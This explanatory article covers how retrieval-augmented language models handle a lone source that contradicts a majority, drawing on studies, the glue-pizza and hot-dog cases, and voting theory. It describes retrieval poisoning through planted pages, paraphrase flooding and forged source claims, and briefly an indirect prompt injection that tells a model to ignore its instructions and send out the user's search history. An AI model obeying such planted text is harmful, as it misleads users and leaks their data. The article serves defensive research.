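# Weighing a lone dissenting source against a consensus in AI reasoning

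## The problem: one source against many

A language model that answers questions from documents often receives documents that disagree, with most giving one answer and one or a few giving another. The model, or the software around it, has to determine how much weight to give the minority. A dissenting document may be a mistake, a joke, or a forgery published to change the answer, but it may also be the only one that is right. Statisticians, computer network engineers and philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, and researchers now study it in language models.

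### Answering from retrieved passages

The problem usually arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using documents fetched by a search system. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases. In the retrieval phase, the system picks the k passages most relevant to the question from a knowledge base, which may be a company's files or the whole web. In the generation phase, it joins an instruction, the question and the k passages into one text, and the model responds to that text. Nothing in this basic design marks a passage as true or false. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and Perplexity all build on RAG.

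Here, a passage is one retrieved piece of text, and a source is the person, outlet or organization it comes from. One source can supply many passages.

Developers add retrieval because parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training, has gaps and goes out of date. But a model that learned about Mount Everest in training still has that knowledge when a retrieved passage names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work in which RAG systems given contradictory documents often passed on the misinformation, picked an answer arbitrarily, or used parametric knowledge to break the tie. Xiang and colleagues leave parametric knowledge out of their analysis, on the ground that nobody would need retrieval if it were available and reliable. This reasoning is a little too simple,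 because a model can lack the answer to a question and still know enough to rule out a bad one.

Passages conflict for several reasons besides deceit. Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions, to mix these reasons together. One example asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998, which is wrong, and other retrieved text is noise. Because the question is ambiguous, a system should give both valid years and drop the wrong one. A system that always keeps the most common answer will omit the professor's birth year whenever the basketball player has more pages. In RAMDocs, each valid answer has between one and three supporting documents. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date in real ones with a plausible wrong one, so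 they read as smoothly as the true documents.

Sources can also conflict because some are out of date. When a fact changes, the first page to report the change contradicts every older page on the subject, even though those pages may have been right when they were written. Correct new information therefore often appears in only one source at first.

An attacker who gets a page into the search results can use it to deceive a model in two ways. The page can make a false claim, like the one about Mount Fuji, or it can contain a command telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and send the user's search history somewhere. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. A system could in principle refuse every command that arrives inside a passage and lose nothing, because the passages are there to supply information. The problem of the lone dissenter concerns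 claims, which the system cannot reject wholesale because they are the information it needs.

### Hijack

A hijack is an error in which a false minority view changes an answer that would otherwise have been right. The best-known example dates from May 2024, soon after Google put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of search results across the United States. When someone searched for help with cheese that would not stick to pizza, Digital Trends reported that the summary included the line "You can also add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue". The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke.

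Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the affair, that it builds the summaries to show only information that top web results back up, and that errors therefore tend to come from misread queries, misread language or a shortage of good pages. It attributed the glue answer to sarcastic forum content, and another notorious answer, about how many rocks a person should eat, to a shortage of good pages. Practically nobody had asked that question before, and one of the few pages that addressed it was satire that a geological software provider had republished. Google then limited the use of satire and user-generated content, but Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared.

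The word "also" in the glue advice shows that glue was listed alongside other suggestions. Probably none of the pages behind those suggestions warned against glue, since nobody thinks to write such a warning, so the majority view against it went unstated.

A more recent case was deliberate. Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a contest in South Dakota that had never taken place, and Germain put himself first. Within 24 hours, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were giving his ranking to anyone who asked. The field was empty: Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that search interest in the topic was a flat line. Germain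 also found companies using the trick in earnest, in one case with a fake study behind reviews of a medical product. (In the same interview he remembered the glue as a quarter of a cup, twice the recorded amount. Honest slips like this put conflicting passages on the web as well.)

What happened next is more relevant to voting. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but it failed to displace him. Germain thinks this was because his claim appeared in several places by then. His own BBC article had repeated the ranking in order to call it false, and a few blog posts had repeated it too. If he is right, pages that debunked the claim helped keep it in place, and several passages that all came from one joke outweighed a new claim that was just as false.

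In both cases, hardly any page contradicted the false one, so neither is a clean test of one source against many. They show how little support a false claim needs to succeed when few pages cover a topic. For topics that many pages cover, the evidence is experimental. Xiang and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent for attacks on undefended systems, in an evaluation focused on small numbers of malicious passages, such as one in ten.

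### Suppression

Suppression is the opposite error, in which a system ignores a correct minority because a mistaken majority outnumbers it. Medicine has an unusually well-documented example. For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the duodenum just below it, as damage from gastric acid. Their dictum was "No acid, no ulcer", and specialists argued over which drugs and operations reduced acid best (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*).

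In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in stomach biopsies. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and they examined 100 consecutive patients. Their 1984 paper in The Lancet, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reported bacteria in specimens from 58 of the patients, including almost all who had ulcers or active chronic gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining). Marshall and Warren proposed that the bacteria might be an important factor in causing these diseases.

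The Australian gastroenterology society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, and Marshall's was one of them, according to *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997). The Lancet's editor wanted to publish the 1984 paper but struggled to find reviewers who agreed that it was important. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist who later became a leading researcher on the bacterium, thought a 1983 talk by Marshall was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard".

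The majority had reasons for its view: drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, people with more acid were more likely to get them, and most physicians believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. The well-known weak point was that the ulcers came back. Marshall, Warren and their collaborators studied relapse in a trial of patients with duodenal ulcers. Thagard reports that over 12 months, ulcers came back in 84 percent of the patients who still carried the bacterium and 21 percent of those who had got rid of it. Critics replied that bismuth, part of the treatment, might be healing the ulcers in some other way. An Austrian team left the bismuth out, and ulcers recurred in 2 percent of patients who took antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, compared with 85 percent of those who took the acid-reducing drug alone.

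A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. But in 1995, about 75 percent of ulcer patients were still getting mainly acid-reducing drugs and only 5 percent were getting antibiotics, according to the US CDC's *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) announcing Marshall and Warren's prize attributes more than 90 percent of duodenal ulcers and up to 80 percent of gastric ulcers to the bacterium, now called Helicobacter pylori.

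Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the literature of the decade before 1954 and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Popular accounts blame a study published that year, in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuited to detecting spiral ones. The three also identify several other influences, including an operation that worked, earlier bacterial claims that nobody could replicate, and a fashion for psychological explanations. Detecting copied sources is therefore not enough to stop a consensus from suppressing a dissenting source, since a majority can be wrong without sharing a common original.

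The ulcer story is famous because the dissenters turned out to be right, so it does not show how often dissenters are right. Estimating that requires at least a rough model of how reports relate to the truth.

### The odds rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and exactly one is true. Each source gives the true answer with the same probability p, independently of the others. Write the odds of A as the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and call the odds before any report arrives the prior odds. A report in favour of A turns up with probability p if A is true and with probability 1−p if B is true. By Bayes's rule, then, each such report multiplies the odds of A by p/(1−p), and each report in favour of B divides them by the same factor. With s supporting reports and o opposing ones:

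posterior odds = prior odds × (p/(1−p))^(s−o)

In one example, three reports support A and one supports B, each with an accuracy of 0.7, and the prior odds are even. Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The report for B cancels one of the three for A, so the odds of A are (7/3)² = 49/9, about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

The formula depends only on the margin, so 51 reports against 49 also give 0.845. The dissenter is right with the remaining probability, 0.155. A system that always sides with three reports against one will therefore suppress a correct dissenter in about 15 percent of such splits, even when every condition of the rule holds. Always siding with the dissenter would be far worse, with an error rate of about 85 percent.

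A model's knowledge from training can enter through the prior odds. If that knowledge gives it good grounds to put the probability of A below 9/58, about 0.155, it should favor the lone report for B over the three for A. The prior alone would be enough to reject a claim that glue belongs on pizza.

The rule assumes that the accuracy is known, that the reports are independent and that nobody is choosing them strategically. If the true accuracy is 0.6, the same split gives A a probability of only 0.69, and if it is below 0.5, the majority answer is probably wrong. If the three supporters copied one original, they count as one report against one, and the probability drops to 0.5. If an attacker planted all three and would have done so regardless of the truth, they carry no information, and the single honest report leaves A at 0.3. The rule doesn't apply if the question is ambiguous, as when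 two people are named Michael Jordan, because there is no single true answer to assign odds to.

If the formula is applied to the ulcer debate with nine papers for acid, one for bacteria, and an accuracy of 0.7 for each, the odds come out at nearly 880 to 1 for acid. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are wrong. Nine specialists who share the same training, the same theory and the same fairly effective drugs are not independent observers, and their accuracy on this question was far below 0.7.

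Xiang and colleagues argue that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone. They set aside questions that fail this test, and they do not rely on search rankings or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. This limit is reasonable for a defence against poisoning, but it does not help when the minority is correct. A count of three passages against one is the same whether the lone source is false, like Germain's hot-dog page, or correct, like Marshall and Warren's paper.

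## What language models do when retrieved documents disagree

Under the odds rule, an answer should depend on how many independent reports support it, how accurate those reports are, and how probable the answer was beforehand. Repeating a report or moving it from the top of the prompt to the bottom should change nothing. Researchers have varied these features separately in dozens of language models, and most respond strongly to repetition and at least somewhat to order. The detailed evidence comes mainly from open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training, and a rough measure of its size), because researchers can see the probability these models assign to each possible answer. Few such tests cover the strongest commercial models of 2026.

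### One answer and no mention of the conflict

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and asked a question that all three answered. For example, the text named Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith in different places as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country. No answer was correct, so a good response would point out the contradiction. The ten models that wrote out their answers gave a single name in 82.6 percent of responses, mentioned more than one in 14.2 percent, and declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in 3.1 percent.

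In a June talk, Kurfalı (2026) called this failure conflict blindness and distinguished it from hallucination. Unlike a hallucinated answer, a conflict-blind answer has support in the documents, but it leaves out an equally well supported alternative. A user who checks the cited passage will therefore find nothing wrong.

The larger commercial models of 2025 did better. In a trial run on 50 of the documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually did not choose a side. But Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, got a very different result from GPT-5.2, a newer model from December 2025. They placed two conflicting sentences in real news articles, so that one article named John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band and another named John Ashwren. GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in none of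 2,400 cases when the text was about 1,000 words long, and in 13 of 2,400 when it was about 25,000. The other eleven models did about as badly.

The instructions explain part of this. The prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting. When the researchers removed that sentence in some follow-up runs, the models reported more conflicts but still left a large majority unreported. Models find more contradictions when a user asks them to look. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which top models, told to search for contradictions, identified about 60 percent of the planted ones. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that three closed commercial models tended to express uncertainty when they received conflicting evidence. Whether models report a conflict therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the wording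 of the prompt, and newer models are not reliably better.

### How much the majority counts

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built a dataset called GroupQA to study how a model that gives only one answer picks it from a larger set of passages. The dataset contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. For each question, Naphade searched Google for both the affirmative and the negative statement, and kept the question only if each side had at least one supporting document. The average question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between the two sides. A model receives the most relevant paragraph of each document, without its source or date.

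Four models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Alibaba, agreed with the majority of the documents on 68 to 73 percent of the questions in GroupQA. These figures overstate the majority's influence, because the models often leaned the same way before they received any documents. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority on 70 percent of the questions, but the documents changed only 10.4 percent of its answers, so it must have already agreed on at least about 60 percent. This is unsurprising, since training data and Google results come from much the same web. The questions are also contested, so GroupQA can show what changes an answer but not whether the change is an improvement.

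Documents had far more effect when they all agreed. On a subset of 200 questions, Naphade supplied only documents that opposed the model's initial answer, adding up to ten. Between 63 and 68 percent of answers flipped, and those that did needed only 1.3 to 1.5 documents on average. So one passage is often enough to change an answer when no other passage contradicts it, which fits the glue and hot-dog cases. When Naphade began with one document on each side, fewer answers changed and each change took more documents. A single opposing passage thus gives some protection against a hijack, even if the model never mentions that passage.

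### Source labels

GroupQA leaves out where each passage came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how that information affects 13 open models. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions in a multiple-choice question. Because the details were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers in training.

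A model may still favor one version for reasons unrelated to its source. In the Xaltruvia experiments, for example, Kurfalı and Östling found that one Llama model had strong and unexplained preferences among the made-up names. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without source labels and took the difference:

source preference = P(answer A, with labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

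Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55 percent when neither table has a label. If labeling table A with a government agency's name and table B with a social media user's name raises that probability to 70 percent, the source preference is 15 percentage points in the agency's favor. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is reasonable as a rough guess at accuracy, but it would have favored the medical establishment over Marshall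 and Warren.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to discover these preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked the same models directly about credibility, in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behavior but was stronger, while in 38 it was the opposite of the behavior.

Anyone who writes a passage can also write its label. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested how such claims of origin affect models' answers. They gave models an arithmetic problem together with a message that proposed a wrong answer. Models adopted that answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". The median gap across nine models was 17.6 percentage points, although no model had any evidence that a calculator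 existed. Models adopted the wrong answer even more often when the message appeared in the position reserved for software tools. Kawada and Kellis point out that if a model judges origin only from text that an attacker can write, the attacker gets the full benefit of the claimed origin. They suggest adding a cryptographic tag that software checks outside the text.

The language of a passage can affect its influence. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of two conflicting sentences and changed nothing else. Most models were biased against the Russian version, and models also tended to favor the language of the question. GPT-5-mini chose the English version over one in another language 221 times, but chose the Russian version only 38 times. A correct minority report in Russian would therefore start at a disadvantage unrelated to its accuracy.

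### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition easily overturns the ranking of sources. They set a government agency's claim against a rival claim from social media, which was among the least favored sources, and strengthened the rival in three ways:

- Two different users each supply an identical table, so the prompt contains the claim twice and there is a true majority.
- The names of two different users head a single table, so there is a true majority but the prompt contains the claim only once.
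- One user's table appears twice, so there is repetition but no majority.

The two users with separate tables shifted the source preference by an average of 33.90 percentage points compared with one table against another. The single user whose table appeared twice shifted it by 30.04 points, and the two users who shared a table shifted it by 6.17. The models switched to the social media claim in both designs with a duplicate table, but stayed with the government when the two users shared a table.

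The models mostly responded to how often a claim appeared in the prompt. Reprinting one user's table had almost nine-tenths of the effect of adding a second user with their own table, while naming a second supporter without reprinting the table had little effect. Yet under the odds rule, a second report should matter only if it is independent, which a reprint is not. The tables were exact copies and the models had to answer without reasoning first, so the effects may differ in size for ordinary web pages.

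Kurfalı and Östling found the same tendency in running text. They repeated one of the three Xaltruvia statements and estimated how much this multiplied the odds that a model would choose it. In their baseline layout, showing the statement five times instead of once multiplied the odds by about 63 for Llama-3.1-8B, 8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. For GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, the factor was 28. The effect doesn't shrink steadily with model size, since Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller factor than Qwen2.5-32B.

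Exact copies are easy for software to remove, so paraphrases are a more realistic danger. In GroupQA, Naphade compared distinct documents that opposed a model's initial answer with paraphrases of a single opposing document:

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct documents | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents per flip | Paraphrases per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
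| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did in every model, but it took more of them on average to flip an answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The averages in the last two columns cover only the answers that flipped, so answers that flipped only after many paraphrases raise the average in the last column.

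Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as consensus. That may be right, but the gap has at least two other possible explanations. First, the average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so there would often be fewer than ten distinct opposing documents to use, while a language model can produce unlimited paraphrases. Second, a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, whereas the distinct documents were scraped web text, much of it weak, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favor text written by language models. The smallest gap, 6.4 percentage points, is about 13 questions out of 200. The data do clearly show that paraphrases of one document can sway a model roughly as much as several separate documents can, which is a problem for any system that has to resist planted pages.

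The effect is weaker when the model already has an opposing document. After Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B one document on each side, adding distinct documents influenced the model more than adding paraphrases. The smaller models did not show this consistently.

Kawada and Kellis report an apparent exception. In their arithmetic tests, models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool's message, but a second message with different wording still shifted their answers. No other message contradicted the repeated one, and the models could work on the problem themselves. Schuster's models had only two contradictory tables about a fictional person to rely on. Perhaps repetition matters most when a model has no other way to choose between conflicting sources, though no experiment here tests that directly.

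Instructions help only a little. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The models moved back toward their original source preferences, but in most cases the instructions did not fully restore them.

Training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained it to respond to prompts with a duplicate table as the original model responded to the same prompts without the duplicate. The training minimized

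0.2 × KL(original without repeat ‖ copy without repeat) + 0.8 × KL(original without repeat ‖ copy with repeat)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The part weighted 0.2 keeps the copy's ordinary behavior close to the original's, and the part weighted 0.8 penalizes any change that a duplicate causes. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent in contests between a government source and an unlabeled table, and kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government. The training examples contained only newspapers and individuals, so the lesson carried over to kinds of source that the copy had not met in training.

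This result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model on artificial tables. After training, the effect of two users with separate tables was closer to that of two users who shared one, which was small to begin with. A model that learns to ignore repeated text may therefore also undervalue real corroboration when independent sources happen to use the same words.

### Order

Studies disagree about the effect of order. In GroupQA, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one. In arithmetic, by contrast, Kawada and Kellis found that later messages had more influence. The Xaltruvia study's detailed results show no general bias toward recent statements, although its summary lists one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third statement's odds were about one-eighth of the first's when all three statements appeared together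 at the start of the text, but about 14 times the first's when they were spaced out near the end.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents that settle on shared conventions, includes a test that closely resembles the problem of a lone dissenter. A model received five records, four favoring one convention and one favoring another. Moving the lone record from the oldest position to the newest raised the probability of the minority convention by 67.7 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 3.8 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. With two records against one, the increases were 90.3 and 27.6 points. The smaller model could therefore follow the minority record or disregard it on the same evidence, depending on which record came last. Order also affected the larger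 model, which usually ranked the minority convention first when the two newest records both favored it.

The best evidence on frontier models comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models short summaries of real experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. To test for order effects, they placed one strong piece of supporting evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. They found no detectable advantage for the first position in OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, putting the evidence first lowered the odds by about 6 percent compared with the later positions, a difference that would rarely change an answer.

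That is a large improvement on the 14-billion-parameter model, but the tests were not equally hard. The nine other summaries in the biology lists were neutral filler, so order may still matter when several strong passages contradict each other. Reasoning before answering probably reduces the effect of order. In the same test, the first position had an advantage of about 17 percent in the odds when an open Qwen3 model answered immediately, and about 5 percent when it reasoned first.

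### Parametric knowledge

Most of the experiments on labels and repetition used invented facts to keep training out of the picture. Kawada and Kellis did the opposite. They measured the probability that a model gave to each candidate answer before it received any message, and then measured how a message changed those probabilities. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters, in arithmetic, logic and several sciences. Their model of the process generalizes the odds rule:

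final odds = (prior odds)^w × t

Both odds compare the message's proposed answer with an alternative. The factor t is the strength of the message, including any claimed authority, and w is the weight of the model's earlier probabilities. When w = 1, the formula is Bayes's rule. In the nine models tested on multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the earlier probabilities had too little weight in all of them.

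For example, suppose a model initially favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 100 to 1, and a message then favors the wrong one by a factor of 20. Under Bayes's rule, the correct answer stays ahead by 5 to 1. With w = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to about 6.3 to 1, and the wrong answer ends up ahead by about 3 to 1. The discount was steeper for messages from a software tool than for messages from a user. In Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, w fell to zero for tool messages, so the earlier odds had no influence.

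Because w is usually above zero, a message succeeds more easily when the model already gave the proposed answer a fairly high probability. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to each arithmetic problem and compared it with other wrong numbers about equally far from the correct answer. When a message proposed one of these numbers, Gemma-4-31B adopted its most common wrong answer 65.4 percent of the time and the comparison numbers only 6.4 percent of the time. Both 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their most common wrong answers 99 percent of the time.

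This makes familiar errors the most dangerous kind. A Bayesian reader would also give more credence to a plausible claim, but would discount a source known to make the same mistakes as the reader. The models don't apply that discount. When a popular misconception appears in both their training data and a retrieved page, the page looks like independent confirmation, though both may have the same origin. Tests that plant random wrong answers will therefore underestimate the risk.

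Wrong messages do the most harm on problems that a model can usually solve alone. On those problems, a message with a nearly correct number cut accuracy from 76 to 22 percent in one comparison and from 100 to 41 percent in another. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, the same kind of message raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, perhaps because the number narrowed the search. The right level of trust in a source therefore differs between the two kinds of problem.

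When all the documents in GroupQA contradicted the model's answer, most answers flipped, which suggests a weak prior. The documents changed only 10 to 22 percent of answers when they were split almost evenly, but in that case their effects would largely cancel. In the arithmetic tests, nothing contradicted the message the model received.

Naphade also reports that larger models shift less from their initial answers, and that Llama-3.1-70B shifted its probabilities by only 0.0074 on average. That figure is doubtful as an average size of shift, because it matches the change in the model's mean probability of "yes", where shifts toward yes and no cancel out, and because Naphade's own trend line gives about 0.12 for a model of that size. The trend line falls only from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion. Kawada and Kellis found that size did not determine how a model weighed messages,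 and that two Llama models of the same size behaved differently.

### Checks and explanations that do not govern the answer

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models can check a suspicious claim and act on the result, using logic puzzles in which checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They showed each model solutions that broke the rules and asked in a separate prompt whether they were valid. When they had room to work through the check, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90 percent of the invalid solutions. But when the same solutions came with a request to solve the puzzle, all 12 models adopted them 93 to 100 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution in the separate check but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

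The models in these experiments did little reasoning before answering. In related science problems, ten of the 12 used a median of 33 tokens (word fragments) or fewer out of an allowance of 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, and it adopted wrong answers 45 percent of the time when its reasoning was shortest, compared with 21 percent when it was longest. A frontier model that reasons at length might therefore do much better, but developers shouldn't assume that a model that can spot an error will keep it out of its answer.

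Naphade found almost no benefit from step-by-step reasoning in GroupQA, where it shifted probabilities by less than half a percentage point. However, the model received the instruction to reason only after giving its first response, so the result is better evidence about reconsidering an answer than about reasoning toward one.

A model's account of its own evidence is also unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on only 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11 percent for random guessing among about nine documents per question. Part of the shortfall may come from the test, because removing one of two similar documents changes little even when their shared content decides the answer. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a lone passage changed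 an answer should rerun the question without that passage.

### How frontier models combine opposing evidence

Igoe and colleagues also tested direct contradiction. They took a result that supported a hypothesis and constructed a mirror image that opposed it with equal strength. They then showed a model each result alone and both together. If the model weighs evidence consistently, the effect of seeing both should equal the two separate effects combined. GPT-5.6-Sol came within about 6 percent of that, measured in odds, and Claude Opus 5 missed it by a factor of about 1.4. The open Qwen3 model missed it by a factor of nearly 6 when it answered immediately and about 2 when it reasoned first.

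The sizes of the individual updates were less accurate. Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to new evidence on average, moving its stated probabilities further than the outcomes justified. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, but their stated probabilities were too low. Scored by squared error, these two models did no better than answering 50 percent every time. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true, which the models had no reason to expect, and telling them to start from 50 percent helped somewhat.

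The models also misjudged which results were relevant. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to specific measurements that expert biologists considered more informative. All the models gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works by the same mechanism. Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of the Qwen3 model on real experimental outcomes, and one of them updated by nearly the right amount. These tests used tidy summaries of real experiments, with no forged pages or deliberate copies, so they don't show how the same frontier models would treat one accurate passage among several paraphrases of a false one.

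## What counting votes can and cannot guarantee

Language models respond erratically to repetition, order and labels, so a developer may prefer to have ordinary software count the answers. The order of the passages doesn't affect a count. Mathematicians have studied voting as a way to find the truth since the eighteenth century, and computer scientists worked out around 1980 how many liars a group can tolerate. Their guarantees are exact, but each depends on an assumption about how many participants are wrong.

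### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each voter picks the right answer with the same probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three voters is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1−p). With p = 0.6, this gives

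0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 such voters the figure is about 75 percent, and with 101 it is about 98 percent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time with three voters and only about 2 percent with 101.

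Voting can make a group more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Suppose each source is right with probability 0.9 on nine-tenths of all questions and with probability 0.1 on the remaining tenth, where a misconception is widespread. One source alone is right 82 percent of the time. A majority vote among many such sources is right about 90 percent of the time, but it is wrong on practically every question in the last tenth, where a single source picked at random would get one in ten right.

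*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgments, gives the usual two conditions for majority voting: each voter's accuracy must be above chance, and the voters' errors must not be highly correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives that extra voters eventually stop helping when errors are correlated.

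Language models often fail the condition about correlation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Fifteen independent models, each 80 percent accurate, would have produced a correct majority on 99.6 percent. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody can identify the best model without an answer key.

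Voting did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). One strong model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem, and several methods then each selected one. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, agreement among different models was the best method that didn't use the answer key. The paper attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated, so the two results are consistent.

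### Byzantine agreement

Condorcet's voters make honest mistakes. Computer scientists also plan for Byzantine faults, in which a participant may send any message at all, including different lies to different receivers. The name comes from a story. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who surround an enemy city, communicate only by messenger and may have traitors among them. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who can then compare what they received. A solution has to meet two conditions:

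- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Without signatures, n generals can meet both conditions despite f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) established this bound. Until then, engineers generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

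To see why three generals are too few, suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the loyal commander ordered both lieutenants to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 may be reporting truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases and must therefore attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the rule that loyal lieutenants obey the same order. Further rounds of messages don't help if the traitor keeps lying consistently.

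The result for three generals implies the bound for larger groups. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors among them. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method can handle, so the three generals would have a solution. Since that is impossible, no such method for six can exist. Lamport and colleagues also show that getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of each other is just as hard as getting them to agree on an exact time.

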